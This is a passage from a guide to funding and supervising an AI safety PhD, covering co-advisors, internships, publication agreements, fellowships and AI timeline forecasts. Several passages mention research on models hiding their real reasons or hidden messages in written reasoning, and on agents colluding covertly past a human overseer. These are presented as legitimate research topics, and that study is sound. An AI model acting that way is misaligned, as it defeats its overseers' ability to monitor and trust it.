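| Who owns the results | Whoever the partners agree on | Usually the employer | Whoever the university's rules say |

### Outsiders on the thesis committee

Some universities don't let an outsider be the main advisor. At the University of Minnesota, outside experts can sit on a committee "except in the roles of advisor or chair" (*Request an external committee member*). They must have expertise that nobody on the faculty has, which is easy to show if no professor there works on alignment. The student has to apply at least two months before the exam.

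Universities differ in how much power they give outsiders. At NC State University, external members vote and must approve the thesis, according to the *University Catalog 2026-2027*. *Industry Mentors* describes a weaker role in an engineering department at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Every PhD committee there must include someone from industry, a nonprofit or government, who attends all the meetings but doesn't vote on whether the student passes. Under Ohio State University's *3.5 Committee participation by persons without graduate faculty status*, outsiders without the advisor's approval and a special petition to the Graduate School can help with the research, but can't "play any formal role in examining the student or approving a thesis".

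Not having a doctorate can also be a problem. Washington State University's *External Advisory Committee Member Policy* requires a degree at least equal to the one the student is studying for. This would seem to rule out Neel Nanda, who has no doctorate, from PhD committees. Safety researchers without doctorates are fairly common, so it helps to check for such a rule before asking anyone.

A committee member may see the student only a few times during the PhD, so serving on the committee can't replace regular mentoring. A member who knows about safety is most useful early on, when the committee discusses the student's plan and the member can still point out if the project wouldn't help with safety.

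Some universities outside the US appoint external supervisors. In its *Guidelines for external supervisors*, the University of Melbourne tells them to follow the same policies as staff, warns that their power over students can lead to exploitation, and asks them to refer problems to the committee chair. Students with informal mentors don't have these protections.

### Co-advisors from outside academia

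ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, runs a PhD programme with an industry track, in which a professor and someone from a company, nonprofit or government body supervise the student together. Under the 2024 *Admission Form Industry Track*, the student and both supervisors sign a letter that covers who pays for which years, how the student divides their time and which university awards the degree. The student normally spends at least half of their time at the university and at least six months with the outside partner. If the two organisations already run a joint lab, the student can work there instead. All three agree to meet at least six times a year. ELLIS kept the half-time and six-month rules in its 2026 call, which also gives students up to five months after acceptance to find a co-advisor.

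Two conditions on the form could cause trouble for safety students. The outside advisor must belong to ELLIS unless they have already published with the student at a leading venue. A paper they wrote together during a short fellowship could qualify for this exception. ELLIS also defines an industry partner as an organisation whose central activities don't include academic research and publication. Most companies qualify, but a safety nonprofit that mainly publishes research may not, so a student considering one should ask first.

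The network includes safety researchers. *Work with Sahar Abdelnabi* advertises PhD places in a group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen that works on AI safety, security and alignment.

Sometimes an outside funder helps direct the student's research. In May 2026, the University of Cambridge's engineering department advertised its *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety* (2026), which covers fees and living costs with money from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The student will start by studying how to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and how to prevent it from hiding messages there, which is very close to the question in this report's running example. The university set the scope of the first 18 months in advance. After that, the student, the supervisor and Coefficient Giving will decide together what to investigate next.

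If the PhD takes three and a half years, the funder will have a say in the topic for the last two. The funder may well support projects that are useful for safety but hard to publish. But a student who disagrees with both the supervisor and the funder will probably lose the argument.

The 2026 version of the University of Oxford's governance and safety studentship, *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*, includes a second supervisor for policy from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. That person should be much better than a computer scientist at judging whether governments would use the results. Because the initiative is part of Oxford, no outside employer with its own publishing rules is involved.

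### Working for a lab during the PhD

According to MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team*, Xander Davies leads the Red Teaming group at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, and is also a PhD student at Oxford under Yarin Gal. His group tests the safeguards on the most capable models. In *The Alignment Project*, AISI advertises priority access to top models, which few PhD students have, as a benefit of working there.

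Davies, a PhD student, also mentors people through MATS, providing the outside guidance that other PhD students look for. Most students couldn't copy him, because they would need to be good enough to get the job before finishing their training.

An internship is a more realistic option. Google DeepMind has used its *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form* to find students for full-time research in London on machine learning, safety, security and privacy. Only students enrolled on a degree can apply, so being in a PhD programme is an advantage.

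The Anthropic Fellows programme offers similar work without requiring students to join the company permanently. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it paid $3,850 a week, so a fellow earned in about nine weeks what the median American computer science fellowship pays over nine months. Fellows also got about $15,000 a month for compute. If a GPU costs $2.50 an hour to rent, that covers eight GPUs running all month, while a typical academic can use four.

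Fellows work with Anthropic researchers on a project that fits the company's priorities, but they mostly use open models and public services instead of Anthropic's internal systems. This makes the programme less useful for studying unreleased models but should make the results easier to publish. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers.

The programme is full-time, so a PhD student would need to take a break from the PhD or get their advisor to count the project towards the thesis. Students on an external fellowship should check whether it limits paid work or work for AI companies, and international students may need permission to work.

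### Mentors without a formal role

AISI can give the projects it funds a mentor, an experienced alignment researcher "to bounce ideas off". Its Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with money from several governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), each shortlisted team had a research sponsor at the institute who helped improve the proposal over about three weeks but had no vote on funding it. Once a project is running, the sponsor typically holds monthly calls. Even if each call lasts an hour, that is less than half of Gleave's minimum meeting time, so the student still needs an advisor who meets them regularly.

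PhD students can't usually apply for the AISI grant on their own. The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the university for the whole grant, so a professor normally leads and the student joins as a collaborator. A German student employed by a professor's chair could in principle lead, but AISI also looks for a record of delivering research. The grant can pay a student for their work on the project, but it isn't meant to cover a full four-year PhD. Projects last six to 24 months, so the student needs other money for at least two years. AISI doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants.

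A student can also get a mentor through a PhD fellowship. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate. In *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, the foundation promises fellows opportunities to collaborate with its researchers, advisors and partner organisations. One of the 2026 fellows is Alistair Letcher, a student of Jakob Foerster's at Oxford. The foundation doesn't choose the thesis topic, but it gives the benefits for at most three years and only while the student keeps working in cooperative AI.

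LASR Labs, a London programme in which teams of three or four write a safety paper with a supervisor, says many former participants have continued working with their supervisors after the programme. A student who has done a programme like this may therefore start the PhD with a mentor.

Companies can also provide mentors for students they fund. An undated advert on the University of Edinburgh's *Student opportunities* is for a PhD that Google DeepMind funds and Mirella Lapata supervises, with DeepMind staff as mentors. The student must choose from a list of language and generation topics, none of which is about safety.

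### Who can publish the results

A thesis is normally public, and a student needs permission to include results from an internship in it. AI companies don't seem to publish their intern contracts. Employment contracts in technology typically give the company ownership of what its staff produce, and many require staff to get approval before publishing. A student should ask to see the contract before choosing a thesis topic that depends on the internship.

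Under the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) published grant terms, the recipient, normally the university, owns any intellectual property from the project, and the funders get a free, non-exclusive, worldwide licence to use it. AISI decides restrictions on publication case by case. The funding agreement is typically not negotiable, so the best time for the student to ask about publication is during the three weeks spent improving the proposal.

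ELLIS leaves the partners to agree on who owns the results. It expects students to publish in leading venues, but its 2024 industry form has no section on authorship or on whether a company can review a paper before submission. The form is a useful record of what the three people intended, but it isn't legally binding and anyone can withdraw at any time, so it wouldn't protect a student whose co-advisor's employer wanted to stop a paper.

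### One student's year

Suppose the student who accepted the statistician's offer finds a mentor at an AI company and interns on the mentor's team from June to August. The numbers are invented, except for the six joint meetings a year, which is ELLIS's figure.

| | Working weeks | Hours with the statistician | Hours with the mentor | Hours with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to May | 30 | 30 | 15 | 4 |
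| June to August | 12 | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| September | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole year | 46 | 37 | 41 | 6 |

The student spends 84 hours in meetings and the mentor spends 47, which is more than a full working week. This is one reason most mentors can only help a few students. Without the internship, meeting every other week for all 46 weeks would take the mentor 23 hours, plus the joint meetings.

The two supervisors help with different things. In November the student plans the benchmark with planted hints. The statistician points out that if one model admits to using the hints 30% of the time and another 40%, that difference could easily be due to chance with only 100 questions per model. She suggests 400. The mentor asks whether a dangerous model would hide something as harmless as using a hint in a quiz. At a joint meeting, they agree to add questions in which the hidden reason is something the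 developer has forbidden.

During the internship, the student tests three open-weight models and one that the company hasn't released. The unreleased model's explanations include its real reasons least often. On 24 August she sends the company a draft paper, which she wants to submit to a conference by 25 September. The company asks her to hold the paper until it releases the model in December. The statistician thinks the unreleased model is the most interesting part and wants to submit everything.

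Fortunately, the company, the university and the student had signed an agreement in April:

- The company can remove information about unreleased models, but can't block results on models that are already public.
- It has 30 days to comment on a draft, after which the student can submit it.
- Anything in the submitted paper can also go in the thesis, and results on a model the company has since released can go in too.
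- The student is first author if she runs the experiments and writes the draft. The mentor is second and the statistician last.

The company can therefore remove the unreleased model from the paper, but it can't delay the rest. The company's 30 days end on 23 September, and the student submits two days later. In December the company releases the model, and she adds the missing results to her thesis chapter. The paper isn't the one the statistician wanted, but the student avoids having to settle an argument between her advisor and her employer.

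Without the agreement, the company could probably have held up the whole paper. The student would have missed the deadline and might have had to wait about four months for the next major conference. Under some contracts, she might also have had to leave the chapter out of her thesis.

The agreement protects the student much better than it protects the public. The new model is on sale before anyone outside the company learns that the model hides its reasons. A student who thinks this is unacceptable should test only public models, or negotiate a right to report serious safety problems.

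The mentor probably can't sign for the company, so the student should contact the company's lawyers and the university's contracts office months before the internship. If the company won't allow the work in the thesis, the student can still take the internship and leave the work out. Three months is about 5% of a five-year PhD and 7% of a three-and-a-half-year British one, and an internship teaches enough to justify that time.

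### What can go wrong

Supervisors in different organisations can give conflicting advice, and the student may spend months trying to please both. For example, an advisor in statistics might want another experiment for an imaging grant, while an outside mentor wants the student to drop the project because a newer model has made it irrelevant. Joint meetings help because the two supervisors have to argue with each other. If they still disagree, the student usually has to follow the advisor on what belongs in the thesis. The mentor may still be right about what matters for safety, and the student can save the mentor's idea for a side project.

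Mentors also change jobs. An ELLIS industry advisor represents their employer, so if they leave, the employer has to approve someone else or the arrangement may end. An informal mentor can keep talking to the student from a new job, but may no longer be able to discuss the old data or provide compute. It helps if the student knows a second person on the mentor's team and keeps copies of any code and data the contract allows them to take. A professor's move can also cause problems, because an AISI grant agreement ends if the lead applicant changes university.

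An outside co-advisor's judgement may also be narrow, especially if their company neglects topics that don't suit it. Anthropic fellows' projects have to fit Anthropic's priorities, so a student who wants to study whether companies exaggerate their safety results, for example, would probably need a different mentor.

The hardest problem is studying the models of a company that also provides the student's mentor, compute and perhaps their next job. This can affect the research even if the student is honest, for example if they spend an extra week looking for a mistake in a result that embarrasses the company but accept a flattering result straight away. A student could guard against this by writing down before each experiment how they will check the result, testing models from several companies, and asking an advisor with no connection to the company to look at the data. The paper should also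 state who paid for the work, since readers can't allow for a connection they don't know about.

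## Safety fellowships and doctoral training centres

Charities, companies and governments fund some PhD students directly through fellowships, and others through doctoral training centres that look after a whole cohort. Students with this funding have more say over their thesis topic and often meet others working on similar problems. They still have to find an advisor, and few available advisors know much about safety.

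Funding specifically for safety students has become harder to get. The best-known fellowship took no applications in autumn 2026, and the other main one has reduced its living stipend.

### What changes when someone else pays

A British professor who funds a student at UKRI's minimum rates for 2026–27 spends £27,043 a year on the stipend and fees, or about £95,000 over three and a half years. That is a lot to risk on a topic the professor doesn't work on. If a charity pays instead and the project fails, the professor loses time but no grant money, and the student doesn't owe anyone routine work on another subject. In the three-project example, this difference was enough to change the advisor's first choice.

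Fellowships don't pay for the advisor's time, yet a student with a fellowship needs as many hours of meetings as one without. Fellowship students may get less attention than students working on a grant, because a professor who has to report results to the grant's funder has a pressing reason to read those students' drafts. It makes sense for a student to agree with the advisor on how often they will meet before accepting the place.

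Funders may also limit the topic, require publications in certain places or, in one case, ask for a share of the student's future salary.

### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute's main fellowship for PhD students carries the name of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It is for people who plan to work on AI existential safety during a PhD, and for current PhD students who would otherwise have no funding to do so. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, fellows get:

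- tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension
- $40,000 a year to live on at universities in the US, UK and Canada
- a $10,000 fund for research costs such as travel and computing
- invitations to events with other researchers in the field.

The stipend is less generous than it looks. The median fellowship in American computer science departments pays $34,000 for nine months, or about $45,000 at a full-year rate. The institute already offered up to $40,000 to students starting in 2022, so inflation has reduced the stipend's value since then.

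The $10,000 research fund is modest too. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would rent four GPUs for about six weeks. But when Chen and Jin, two 2022 fellows, announced the 2023 call, they quoted a description in which the $10,000 seems to be an annual sum, which would be much more useful.

The fellowship mainly offers students five years of funding that doesn't depend on an advisor's grant, but they still need an advisor's consent. For the 2024 class, the institute required an advisor to confirm that they would support the student's work on existential safety. Students with two advisors needed both to agree. First-year students who hadn't yet chosen an advisor only had to show that one professor was willing. Fellows who changed advisors could keep the money if the new one gave the same confirmation.

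An advisor who knows nothing about safety, or who rarely meets students, can still promise this support. The institute gave some help with the search. It invited shortlisted applicants for 2022 and 2023 to a session about research groups that would suit them, and it still refunds shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes.

After that, the institute didn't monitor the research closely. Fellows in the 2024 class had to send a progress report of about one page each year. A report that short can show that a student still works on safety, but it can't replace regular feedback on whether the research is likely to be useful.

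### What the institute counts as safety

An existential catastrophe, in the institute's definition, is one that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, for example by causing extinction. The institute funds research into how AI would be most likely to cause such a catastrophe and what research could prevent it. It also funds technical work that could, if it succeeded, help to make the risk extremely low. Its examples include:

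- arguing that solving a certain set of technical problems would reduce the risk, or that an existing set is misguided
- working out which properties of AI systems make a catastrophe more likely, and how to measure them
- making sure that AI systems have no incentive to deceive their overseers or amass resources
- protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks.

Interpretability research counts to the extent that it helps researchers tell whether a system might cause a catastrophe in situations unlike those it has already encountered. Preventing self-driving car crashes or removing racial bias from predictions of reoffending doesn't automatically count, although the institute considers both valuable. General improvements in AI capabilities don't count. A student could still get funding for any of these as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk.

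This definition favours some projects that conferences neglect, such as the threat analysis, which fits it very well. The interpretability study would need a better justification than "it might help with safety", and the statistician's imaging project would need a completely different purpose.

Meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that the research will help. Alex Turner's work on side effects, which he came to regard as pointless for alignment, would have closely matched the institute's examples. A funder can check that a student is trying to solve an important problem, but is much less likely to notice three years later that the method won't work.

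### Seventeen fellows and a pause

The institute's list of PhD fellows in October 2026 had 17 names:

| Class | Fellows | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | Berkeley (4), MIT, ETH Zurich, Cambridge, Toronto |
| 2023 | 2 | Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon |
| 2024 | 2 | Oxford, Stanford |
| 2025 | 2 | Berkeley, Stanford |
| 2026 | 3 | Oxford (2), University of Washington |

The Toronto entry is for Zhijing Jin, who is now an assistant professor there. The class years are also a little uncertain. An August 2026 copy of the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* listed Yawen Duan in the class of 2023 at Cambridge, but by October it listed Duan in the class of 2026 at Oxford.

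Since 2022, each class has had only two or three fellows, about 5% of the roughly 50 new safety students that the professors on the public lists might take on each year. One person who helped review applications in an earlier year thought that most were outstanding and that the programme could grow without losing quality.

The same reviewer noticed that most applications came from a handful of universities. Eleven of the 17 fellows are at Berkeley, Oxford or Stanford. The institute had no geographic restrictions for the 2024 class, so this concentration probably has more to do with who hears about the fellowship and who already has a strong record. Students at Berkeley can also find a safety professor more easily. Someone as isolated as Pablo Moreno was in Madrid would have gained more from the money and the contacts.

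The latest application deadline was 21 November 2025. The Future of Life Institute then decided to take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and has given no date for starting again. According to the institute's *Fellowships*, the pause applies to all of its fellowships, including the postdoctoral one and the *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, which offered governance students the same five years of tuition and $40,000 stipend. Existing fellows will presumably keep their funding, but anyone hoping to start a PhD in 2027 will need another source, even though the institute's faculty list still offers professors the prospect of free funding for students.

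### The pledge to give away half of one's pay

Fellows must agree to donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options, if they take a job within two years of completing the fellowship at a company that is racing to build AGI and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation. The money goes to a charity that the fellow and the institute both accept. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. It believes that moving to one of them from the fellowship is "a net negative for humanity", even if the job is on a safety team.

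The announcements of the 2022 and 2023 calls didn't mention this condition, so the earliest fellows may never have agreed to it.

Suppose a fellow finishes in June 2031 with offers of $160,000 a year from a safety nonprofit and $300,000 plus $200,000 in stock from an AI company. After donating half, they would have $250,000 from the company before tax, $90,000 more than the nonprofit offers. They would owe nothing if they waited until July 2033 to join the company, but they would owe half if they joined in May 2033, and the institute gives no date when the donations end. So the pledge makes a company job less attractive but rarely makes it pay less than a nonprofit one.

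Stock makes the promise harder to keep, because employees of a private company often can't sell their shares when they like and may lose them by leaving early. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a researcher called Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by resigning after four months, because staff have to stay for six before any of it vests. A former fellow in a similar job might have to give away half of their shares before they can sell them, or before they own them.

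Few people seem to have argued about the pledge in public. The best argument for it is that it protects the independence of the research. The institute says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. A student who hopes to earn $500,000 at a company in two years has a reason, which they may not notice, to be gentle about that company's safety record, and halving the reward weakens that reason.

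A second argument is that good people end up helping the companies race, whatever they intended. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected competition to make that harder to avoid: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His prediction is fairly weak evidence, since he had worked there for only four months. But a charity that believes his prediction can reasonably object to paying for five years of training that a company then gets for free.

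The donations could also do some good. The fellow in the example would give away $250,000 a year, enough for six student stipends at the fellowship's rate. A former fellow who stays at a university instead may eventually supervise safety students.

The main objection is that some of the most useful safety jobs are at companies. Their staff can study the most capable models before release, which almost no academic can do. If the people most worried about AI avoid these jobs, the companies will fill them with people who worry less. This objection is strong if safety teams influence what companies do, but weak if they mostly make the companies look responsible.

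Another problem is that a student may still be bound by the pledge seven years after accepting it. By then, any of the companies could have changed its position on regulation, and the student may have children or debts. The pledge makes no difference to students who would never join a company, so it may discourage undecided applicants more than it changes anyone's career.

The condition also leaves some conflicts of interest unaddressed, because it covers only jobs after the fellowship. A fellow could apparently spend two summers as an intern at one of the named companies, or rely on a mentor there, without donating anything. The condition can't do much to slow the companies down, because it affects two or three graduates a year out of the hundreds who join companies.

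The pledge can easily cost the student more money than the fellowship adds. The stipend is at most $12,600 a year more than the median American research assistant earns, or $63,000 over five years. If the fellow in the example has a 30% chance of taking the company job and would stay for two years, the expected donation is $150,000. The extra pay is therefore a poor reason to accept the pledge. Better reasons are the freedom to choose a topic or agreement with the pledge itself. Someone who already has an ordinary fellowship and wants to work on a company's safety team has little reason to sign.

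### The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also funded PhD students since 2025. It chose 16 fellows from 177 applicants in the first year, according to its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. In 2026 it chose 14 from 240, and the success rate fell from 9% to just under 6%. Foundation staff and outside experts judge the proposal's likely impact, the applicant's academic record and their interest in problems that involve several agents.

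For 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation asked only for a CV, a two-page research proposal, two reference letters and a few short answers. Students could apply from any country and department, before or after a university accepted them. At odds of one in 17, an applicant is unlikely to win, but applying is still reasonable because the proposal is short and the student can reuse it when asking safety researchers for comments.

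The Cooperative AI Foundation has changed what it pays fellows. In its first call, it offered each fellow up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, minus any stipend they already had, so a student with $25,000 from their university would get another $15,000. The foundation checked with the university what the student already received, and didn't pay tuition that the university or supervisor would normally cover.

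A top-up like this helps the student much more than it helps the advisor. The table below uses an invented tuition figure of $20,000, which the university charges to whoever funds the student.

| Cost per year | Advisor's grant only | Grant plus top-up | Buterin fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's stipend | $25,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Stipend paid by the advisor's grant | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
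| Tuition paid by the advisor's grant | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Total cost to the grant | $45,000 | $45,000 | $0 |

The student with the top-up earns 60% more but still has to do the work the grant pays for. Only the full fellowship would let them work on safety all week. A top-up gives the student more independence only if they are already funded by a teaching post or a general fellowship instead of a grant.

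For 2026, the foundation limited the living allowance to a few "Scholars", whom it described as among the top 1% of applicants. That would be two or three people out of 240. All fellows got annual budgets for conferences, compute, wellbeing and productivity, along with travel to the foundation's events.

The call for 2027 is broadly similar and closes on 20 December 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* offers budgets for compute, conferences and wellbeing, as well as access to a community of researchers, but its summary doesn't mention living expenses. An applicant who needs a stipend should ask whether there will be Scholars again, and should look for a funded PhD place either way.

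The foundation defines its field quite differently from the Future of Life Institute. It funds research on problems that involve several AI agents, or several people and at least one AI agent, and thinks the most important failures happen when the agents have different goals. It generally won't fund work on aligning one AI system with one person. That rules out much ordinary alignment research, including a study of whether a model gives its user the real reasons for an answer.

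The student could adapt the idea, for example by testing whether two AI agents can pass messages to each other in their written reasoning without their human overseer noticing. Two of the 2026 fellows have similar projects. One is studying the internal circuits that let agents coordinate covertly, and the other is building a test environment with decoy agents that try to draw others into colluding. A student who would rather study a single model shouldn't change topic just to get a conference budget.

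The foundation also prefers work that could matter on a very large scale and will still apply to future systems. It gives coordination between self-driving cars as an example of a topic that is too narrow. It is less keen on theory whose assumptions are too restrictive for the results to be very informative about real AI.

Many of the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellows have advisors in other fields. Of the 14 chosen in 2026, nine were already PhD students. One works on cognitive science at Berkeley with Bill Thompson, another on machine learning theory and game theory at Carnegie Mellon with Maria-Florina Balcan, and a third is at Michigan's School of Information. The fellowship gives these students access to the foundation's researchers, who can comment on whether an idea matters for cooperative AI, while their advisors teach them the methods of their own fields. The 2025 class had more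 students of well-known safety professors, including two advised by Stuart Russell and two at Oxford who worked with Philip Torr and Christian Schroeder de Witt.

### Other funders

Open Philanthropy ran an AI fellowship for PhD students from 2018. In December 2023, OpenAI offered graduate students a one-year Superalignment Fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, so a student who had planned a thesis around that team's support would have had to find other support well before graduating.

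Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a new OpenAI fellowship that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with a monthly stipend, compute support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. They get credits for OpenAI's public services but no access to its internal systems. The fellowship isn't PhD funding, but it could give a PhD student a useful outside mentor if their university lets them take five months away.

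General AI fellowships pay for longer. According to UC San Diego's *Apple Scholars in AI/ML Fellowship*, Apple pays tuition and fees for two academic years from autumn 2026, plus up to $40,000 a year for living expenses and $5,000 a year for research travel. Each scholar gets an Apple researcher as a mentor. The university has to nominate the student, who should be entering the last two or three years of the PhD and can't hold another full fellowship from a company.

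Apple's scheme supports students late in the PhD. This is a good time to stop depending on a grant, because Gleave thinks students should mostly be working on their own ideas by then. But the scheme has the usual problem of a company mentor, and a student who wants to test Apple's own products should probably look for other funding.

AI Singapore's *AISG PhD Fellowship Programme* pays full tuition and up to S$6,700 a month for up to four years at universities in Singapore. Its fellows must publish fundamental AI research in leading venues until the PhD ends. A fellowship like this removes the pressure to work on a professor's grant but adds pressure to publish, so students would probably still leave the threat analysis until last.

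These programmes don't require a safety topic, which can be an advantage because a student can win funding on the strength of their machine learning research and then spend some of their time on safety. However, nobody at the funder will ask about their theory of impact.

### Doctoral training centres

Like a fellowship, a training centre pays the student, but it also does some of the supervision. At Oxford's AIMS centre, for example, students do two short research projects in their first year, so they can see how two professors treat them before they commit to one. Students with a personal fellowship have to judge this from outside a professor's group or by talking to its members.

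Both kinds of programme also give students peers. Buterin fellows meet at occasional events, and the three in the class of 2026 are at two universities, whereas students at a training centre take courses together for most of a year. Members of a cohort can practise arguing about the impact of research, but only if several of them are interested in the same risks.

Doctoral training centres differ in what they mean by safety. The UK's Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, a partnership between King's College London and Imperial College London, concentrates on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. If a warehouse robot plans its route with explicit rules, for example, a researcher may be able to prove that it will never plan to enter an area where someone is working. Nobody can do the same for a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers.

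The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *PhD Programme, Symbolic AI* advertises doctoral training that includes technical and ethics courses, industry projects, internships, hackathons and public engagement. An AI system wrote the advert, so applicants should check the details with the university. The programme looks good for a student who wants to prove that systems obey rules. A student who wants to study deception in language models would find fewer supervisors and fellow students working on that topic, although they could use logical methods to check code that a language model has written.

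The University of York has a newer centre, SAINTS, that studies the safety of autonomous systems throughout their working lives. Its work is closer to traditional safety engineering, where researchers have to show a regulator that a machine is safe enough to use. Its students could learn to build a careful case from evidence, which AI developers increasingly need to do too. But much of this work, like the Future of Life Institute's example of self-driving cars, is about accidents far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

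Government funding for a British training centre normally covers a fixed number of yearly intakes, so the Safe and Trusted AI centre, which opened in 2019, may have used up its original places. Before writing a proposal, applicants should ask whether the centre is admitting students for the year they want, which supervisors have places, and whether any current student is writing a thesis on a similar topic.

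A doctoral training centre usually draws its supervisors from its universities' existing staff, so it can't offer expertise they lack. A student may take a year of excellent courses and then find that the only safety researcher on the list of supervisors has no room for another student. Sponsored places with named supervisors avoid this.

### Comparing the options

| | Who pays | How long | What the student needs from an advisor | Number of students |
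|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin fellowship | Future of Life Institute | Five years, with a possible extension | Confirmation of support for existential safety research (2024 rules) | 17 since 2022; no applications in autumn 2026 |
| Cooperative AI fellowship | Cooperative AI Foundation pays research budgets, and living costs for a few | Up to three years | No promise of support; the student must be enrolled at a university | 16 in 2025, 14 in 2026 |
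| Apple Scholars | Apple | Two years | Nomination by the university | Not stated |
| AI Singapore fellowship | AI Singapore | Up to four years | Nomination | Not stated |
| Oxford's AIMS centre | The centre or a sponsor | Four years | An approved supervisor, chosen after the first year or named in advance | One cohort a year |

For someone starting in 2027, a training centre is probably the best of these options. The Buterin fellowship is closed, the Cooperative AI fellowship probably won't cover living costs, and Apple's money comes too late to help with admission. In the US, where training centres are less common, the closest equivalent is a department that guarantees funding and lets students rotate. Students can add a Cooperative AI fellowship for the contacts and the compute.

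### What the fellows have achieved

The Future of Life Institute lists 15 papers from its PhD fellowship. Eleven come from the laboratory that Zhijing Jin now runs, and the other four involve Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen, Usman Anwar and Yawen Duan. The other 12 fellows have no papers on the list. The list is clearly incomplete, since its latest paper by Casper is from 2023.

The most interesting of these papers for supervision is a 2023 survey of the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models to behave as people want. Casper (MIT), Chen (ETH Zurich) and Anwar (Cambridge) worked on it together. The fellowship's events may have helped bring them together, but safety researchers at different universities often write papers together without sharing a fellowship.

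Jin's career is encouraging because she was a fellow in 2022 and already supervises students, years before most people who started a PhD that autumn could. The fellowship doesn't explain all of her progress, though. One of the 11 papers appeared at NeurIPS 2022, which takes submissions in spring, so she must have done much of the research before the fellowship could have had much effect. Similarly, the institute credits Duan with a 2023 survey of alignment. If the October list is right and Duan joined in 2026, the survey came out three years earlier and can't be a result of joining.

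Several fellows had chosen safety and found good advisors before their awards. Casper was on the 2021 panel advising other students before the first class began. Rachel Freedman, who was on the same panel, became a Cooperative AI fellow in 2025 after years of safety research at Berkeley. Another 2025 fellow already worked for the Cooperative AI Foundation. These people would probably have written safety papers without the award, though perhaps fewer papers or on different topics.

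The Future of Life Institute tried to fund people for whom the money would matter. Applicants for the 2024 class who were already doing a PhD had to explain how the fellowship would let them continue safety research that had no other funding, or switch to safety research. This makes it more likely that some theses wouldn't exist without the fellowship, although applicants had an obvious reason to claim they needed it.

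The Cooperative AI fellowship is too new to judge, since the foundation announced its first class in January 2025. Applications rose 35% the following year, which shows that more students want the funding but not whether the fellows do better research.

Both funders could get better evidence by following up the applicants they nearly chose. If most applicants are as strong as the reviewer thought, the last few to miss out should be very similar to the last few to succeed. Five years later, the funder could ask both groups how often they changed topic, who supervised them and whether they still worked on safety. With only two or three fellows a year, the Future of Life Institute would need to combine several classes for a useful comparison.

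## When the student or the advisor leaves early

A five-year PhD that starts in autumn 2027 ends in autumn 2032. Several well-known forecasters expect AI systems to do much of AI research well before then, so a safety-focused student has to consider leaving partway through. The advisor may also leave, because AI companies keep hiring professors.

### What the 2026 forecasts mean for a 2027 start

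The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, regularly forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, which it defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median date as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. By August, the group's timelines had become slightly shorter, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

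AI timelines became much shorter in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

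Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts conducted in April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Together, these figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

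Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, while an automated coder only has to replace software engineers. The survey is also older than the METR report, and its panel may be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

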